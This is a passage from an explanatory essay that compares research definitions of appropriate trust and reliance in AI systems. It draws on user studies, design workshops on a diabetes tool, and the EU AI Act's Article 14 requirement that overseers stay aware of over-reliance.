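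But researchers within one field often disagree, so inheritance isn't the main cause. Yang and colleagues presented the leaf experiment at a computer science conference, Intelligent User Interfaces, in 2020. Wang and Yin presented their definition, which doesn't mention perceived performance, at the same conference a year later. Researchers also borrow freely from other fields, as Jacovi and colleagues did from Hawley's philosophy.

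The review could understate the differences between fields, because its subject areas included computing, engineering, mathematics, psychology and the social and decision sciences but not the humanities. Including more philosophers would have added definitions without removing the disagreement among computer scientists.

### Different aims

Researchers also want different things from trust. Lee and See wanted people to operate machines safely. Wang and Yin wanted more accurate decisions, and Jacovi and colleagues wanted trust to depend on what the system is really like. Other researchers care most about people who never use the system but are affected by its decisions, such as loan applicants.

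The roof example supports this explanation. The definitions rank the three users differently even when applied to the same complete set of numbers. No further fact about the users' accuracy would settle which ranking is right. An insurer who wants correct answers will prefer user C, and a trainer who wants people to know how good the AI is will prefer user A.

Considering the people affected by a decision can change even more whether trust counts as appropriate. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a framework called contestable AI, which puts the people subject to a decision ahead of the people using the system. Under this framework, trust that comes from an explanation is always inappropriate unless those people can use the explanation to challenge the decision. Suppose a loan officer has an accurate view of a credit-scoring system, follows its good advice and rejects its bad advice. Her trust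 is still inappropriate if it comes from the system's explanations and applicants have no way to appeal. None of the definitions based on accuracy could classify her trust as inappropriate, because they cover only the officer and the system.

This aim has had little influence on experiments. The reviewed studies that had a specific domain were most often about military operations and transport, where the obvious danger is an operator's mistake. Only three of the 46 user studies used interviews, design sessions or think-aloud methods instead of a controlled experiment, and those three consulted medical, mobility and military experts. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that users and other stakeholders have had little say in the research.

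However, researchers with the same aim can define appropriate reliance differently. Schemmer and colleagues and Fok and Weld all want people to make better decisions with AI, but Schemmer and colleagues score reliance by whether the advice was correct, and Fok and Weld object to scoring it that way.

### Measures that became definitions

A less flattering explanation is that researchers chose something easy to count and then called it appropriate trust. Mehrotra and colleagues lend this some support with their finding that the practicalities of an experiment drive how its designers understand the term. In 26 of the 65 articles, people did yes-or-no tasks in which they could follow or reject the AI's recommendation. None of the 65 explained how to calculate appropriate trust when the answer is a quantity, such as a price. If researchers had started from a general idea of appropriate trust,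 at least some would probably have needed to work out how it applies to quantities.

The leaf experiment is the clearest case, because Yang and colleagues' measure of appropriate trust didn't match their definition of it. Wang and Yin then defined appropriate trust by a similar measure.

Counting decisions is not the most common method, though. Nearly 40% of the articles in the review compared what people said about their trust with the system's capabilities. About 26% measured behaviour alone, and nearly 20% used both. The rest had no user study that measured appropriate trust. It is also hard to know whether a paper's definition of trust or its measure came first, since a researcher who already believes that trust includes a willingness to act has a good reason to count actions. And convenience can't explain why philosophers disagree, as most of them don't run experiments.

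So this explanation accounts for how definitions have drifted within experimental research, but not for why there were several to begin with.

### Several properties under one name

Perhaps "appropriate trust" covers several good properties that no single definition could capture: an accurate opinion of a system, good choices about its advice, and trust that would change if the system changed. A person can have any one of these without the others. User A had an accurate opinion of the system but made poor choices. The man who always added 15 points to the laboratory's test results had trust that changed with the system but never matched it.

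The view that the definitions describe different properties fits the evidence better than the view that only one definition is correct. It also explains why the aims matter so much, because each aim makes a different property important. An airline that updates its software every month needs pilots whose trust changes with the system. A hospital that will use a program once, for a single study, doesn't need its doctors' trust to change in this way if they make good decisions.

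Even if each property had its own name, researchers would still disagree about some questions, such as whether anyone can properly trust a machine, or whether it is appropriate to follow a far more accurate AI every time. On these questions, the two sides reach opposite judgements about the same behaviour.

Degachi and colleagues observed several ideas of appropriate trust in their three workshops on a diabetes tool in December 2023. The participants were 13 students involved in AI projects, five from computer science or other technical fields and eight from industrial design. In small groups, they listed the people with a stake in the tool and what each would want, then mapped the design process from first idea to maintenance.

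The researchers sorted what the students said and made into three ways of understanding appropriate trust:

- **Development ethics:** trust depends on whether the developers respected users' privacy and autonomy and built a competent system that suits its task. One student wanted the developers to collect only the patient data they needed.
- **Communication of trustworthiness:** trust depends on whether the system makes its limits clear and shows where data comes from and goes. A student compared appropriate trust to mastery, meaning that people know how and when to use a technique.
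- **Interactivity:** trust depends on whether users can control the system, correct it and adapt it to their needs. One suggestion was a slider for choosing how much to be told.

Competence dominates the published definitions of appropriate trust, but it was only one of four concerns under development ethics. Degachi and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to look beyond competence if they want designers to be able to use the concept.

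The students did not fall into three separate groups, since Degachi and colleagues quote one of them, P2, in support of all three views, with remarks on patients' needs, explanations and the slider. This is what one would expect if appropriate trust has several aspects and people attend to whichever matters for the problem they are working on.

The workshops are weak evidence about what designers in general think. All the students discussed the same medical case, and a workbook and slides had introduced them to appropriate trust beforehand. Two of the researchers had already argued in print that trust has many facets. The students were also asked to design for appropriate trust, so many of their answers describe how to produce it rather than what it is. Under interactivity, most of their reasons were about fostering trust. They paid less attention to when trust would be too high, although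 a slider could make patients trust a bad diabetes tool more.

### One definition or several?

Mehrotra and colleagues want researchers to agree on what appropriate trust means. They think the many overlapping terms confuse readers, especially new graduate students. Benk and colleagues likewise write that "a unified language is necessary to compare results". For example, suppose one experiment finds that explanations increase appropriate trust and another finds that they reduce it. If the first measured people's estimates of accuracy and the second measured their final decisions, both findings could be correct, and averaging them would be meaningless.

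Yet both groups also give reasons to keep several concepts. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend that researchers define and measure related concepts, such as warranted trust, separately. They also advise designers to decide early which aspect of appropriate trust matters most for their product.

In one of their two proposals, Benk and colleagues go further and suggest that researchers stop defining and measuring trust in advance and instead study things that make trust possible, such as whether an explanation is useful. Their example is a clinic where an AI looks for small fractures in X-rays. Surgeons, patients and data scientists all deal with the AI, and its role may change over time. Researchers would learn little about how well all these people work with it from a single trust score measured in a laboratory, where one person checks a list of the AI's answers.

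Lee, who helped make calibration the standard account, has since moved away from it as a goal. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Lee and Chiou later argued that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, with automation that responds to its users, rather than aim to maximise or even calibrate trust.

Most of these definitions are compatible. Researchers could agree on one meaning for each of "calibrated", "warranted" and "appropriate reliance" without deciding which should be called appropriate trust. That would make results comparable and have few drawbacks. Choosing one property as the only standard would have more, because a study that reported only the accuracy of people's beliefs would leave out C's good decisions, and one that reported only decisions would leave out B's inflated opinion of the AI.

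Keeping several definitions also has a drawback, because people can pick the one that suits them. Suppose a company sells the roof-checking AI and all its customers behave like User B. The company could call their trust appropriate because each customer gets 80 answers right, the most anyone could get without a way to spot the AI's errors. A critic could note that these customers overestimate the AI's accuracy by 15 percentage points and call their trust inappropriate. Both could cite a published definition. Asking researchers and companies to name their definition before they collect data would prevent some of this.

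### A legal duty without a standard

A regulator sometimes has to make the choice. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

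Article 14 sets no standard for the right amount of reliance, such as an error rate or share of accepted recommendations above which a person is over-relying. It also doesn't mention under-reliance, although overseers who dismiss correct warnings can cause harm too. The research has a similar emphasis, with 45% of the articles with user studies in Mehrotra and colleagues' review focusing on detecting overtrust.

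Other parts of the article resemble several of the definitions but don't specify one. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, which is close to matching perceived with actual performance. They must also be able to disregard or override its output in any particular situation, which is similar to O'Neill's condition that people be free to refuse.

Awareness is a modest requirement. Suppose User B oversaw a high-risk system with the same record as the roof AI and saw a warning about over-reliance every time he logged in. He could read the warning, remember it and still accept every recommendation. He would be over-relying by the definition in Yang and colleagues' table, but not by a standard that judges his strategy.

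*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives awareness of over-reliance as an example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but to check whether a warning keeps people aware of over-reliance, she would have to study the people, and she would run into the same measurement problems that researchers have.

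The Act is much more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can check this without knowing how much either person trusts the system.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new dates, citing delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by EU product law. Systems on the market before the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public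 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Commission also has to write guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The guidelines or the technical standards could define over-relying, but whoever writes them would have to choose the definition, because the Act doesn't supply one.
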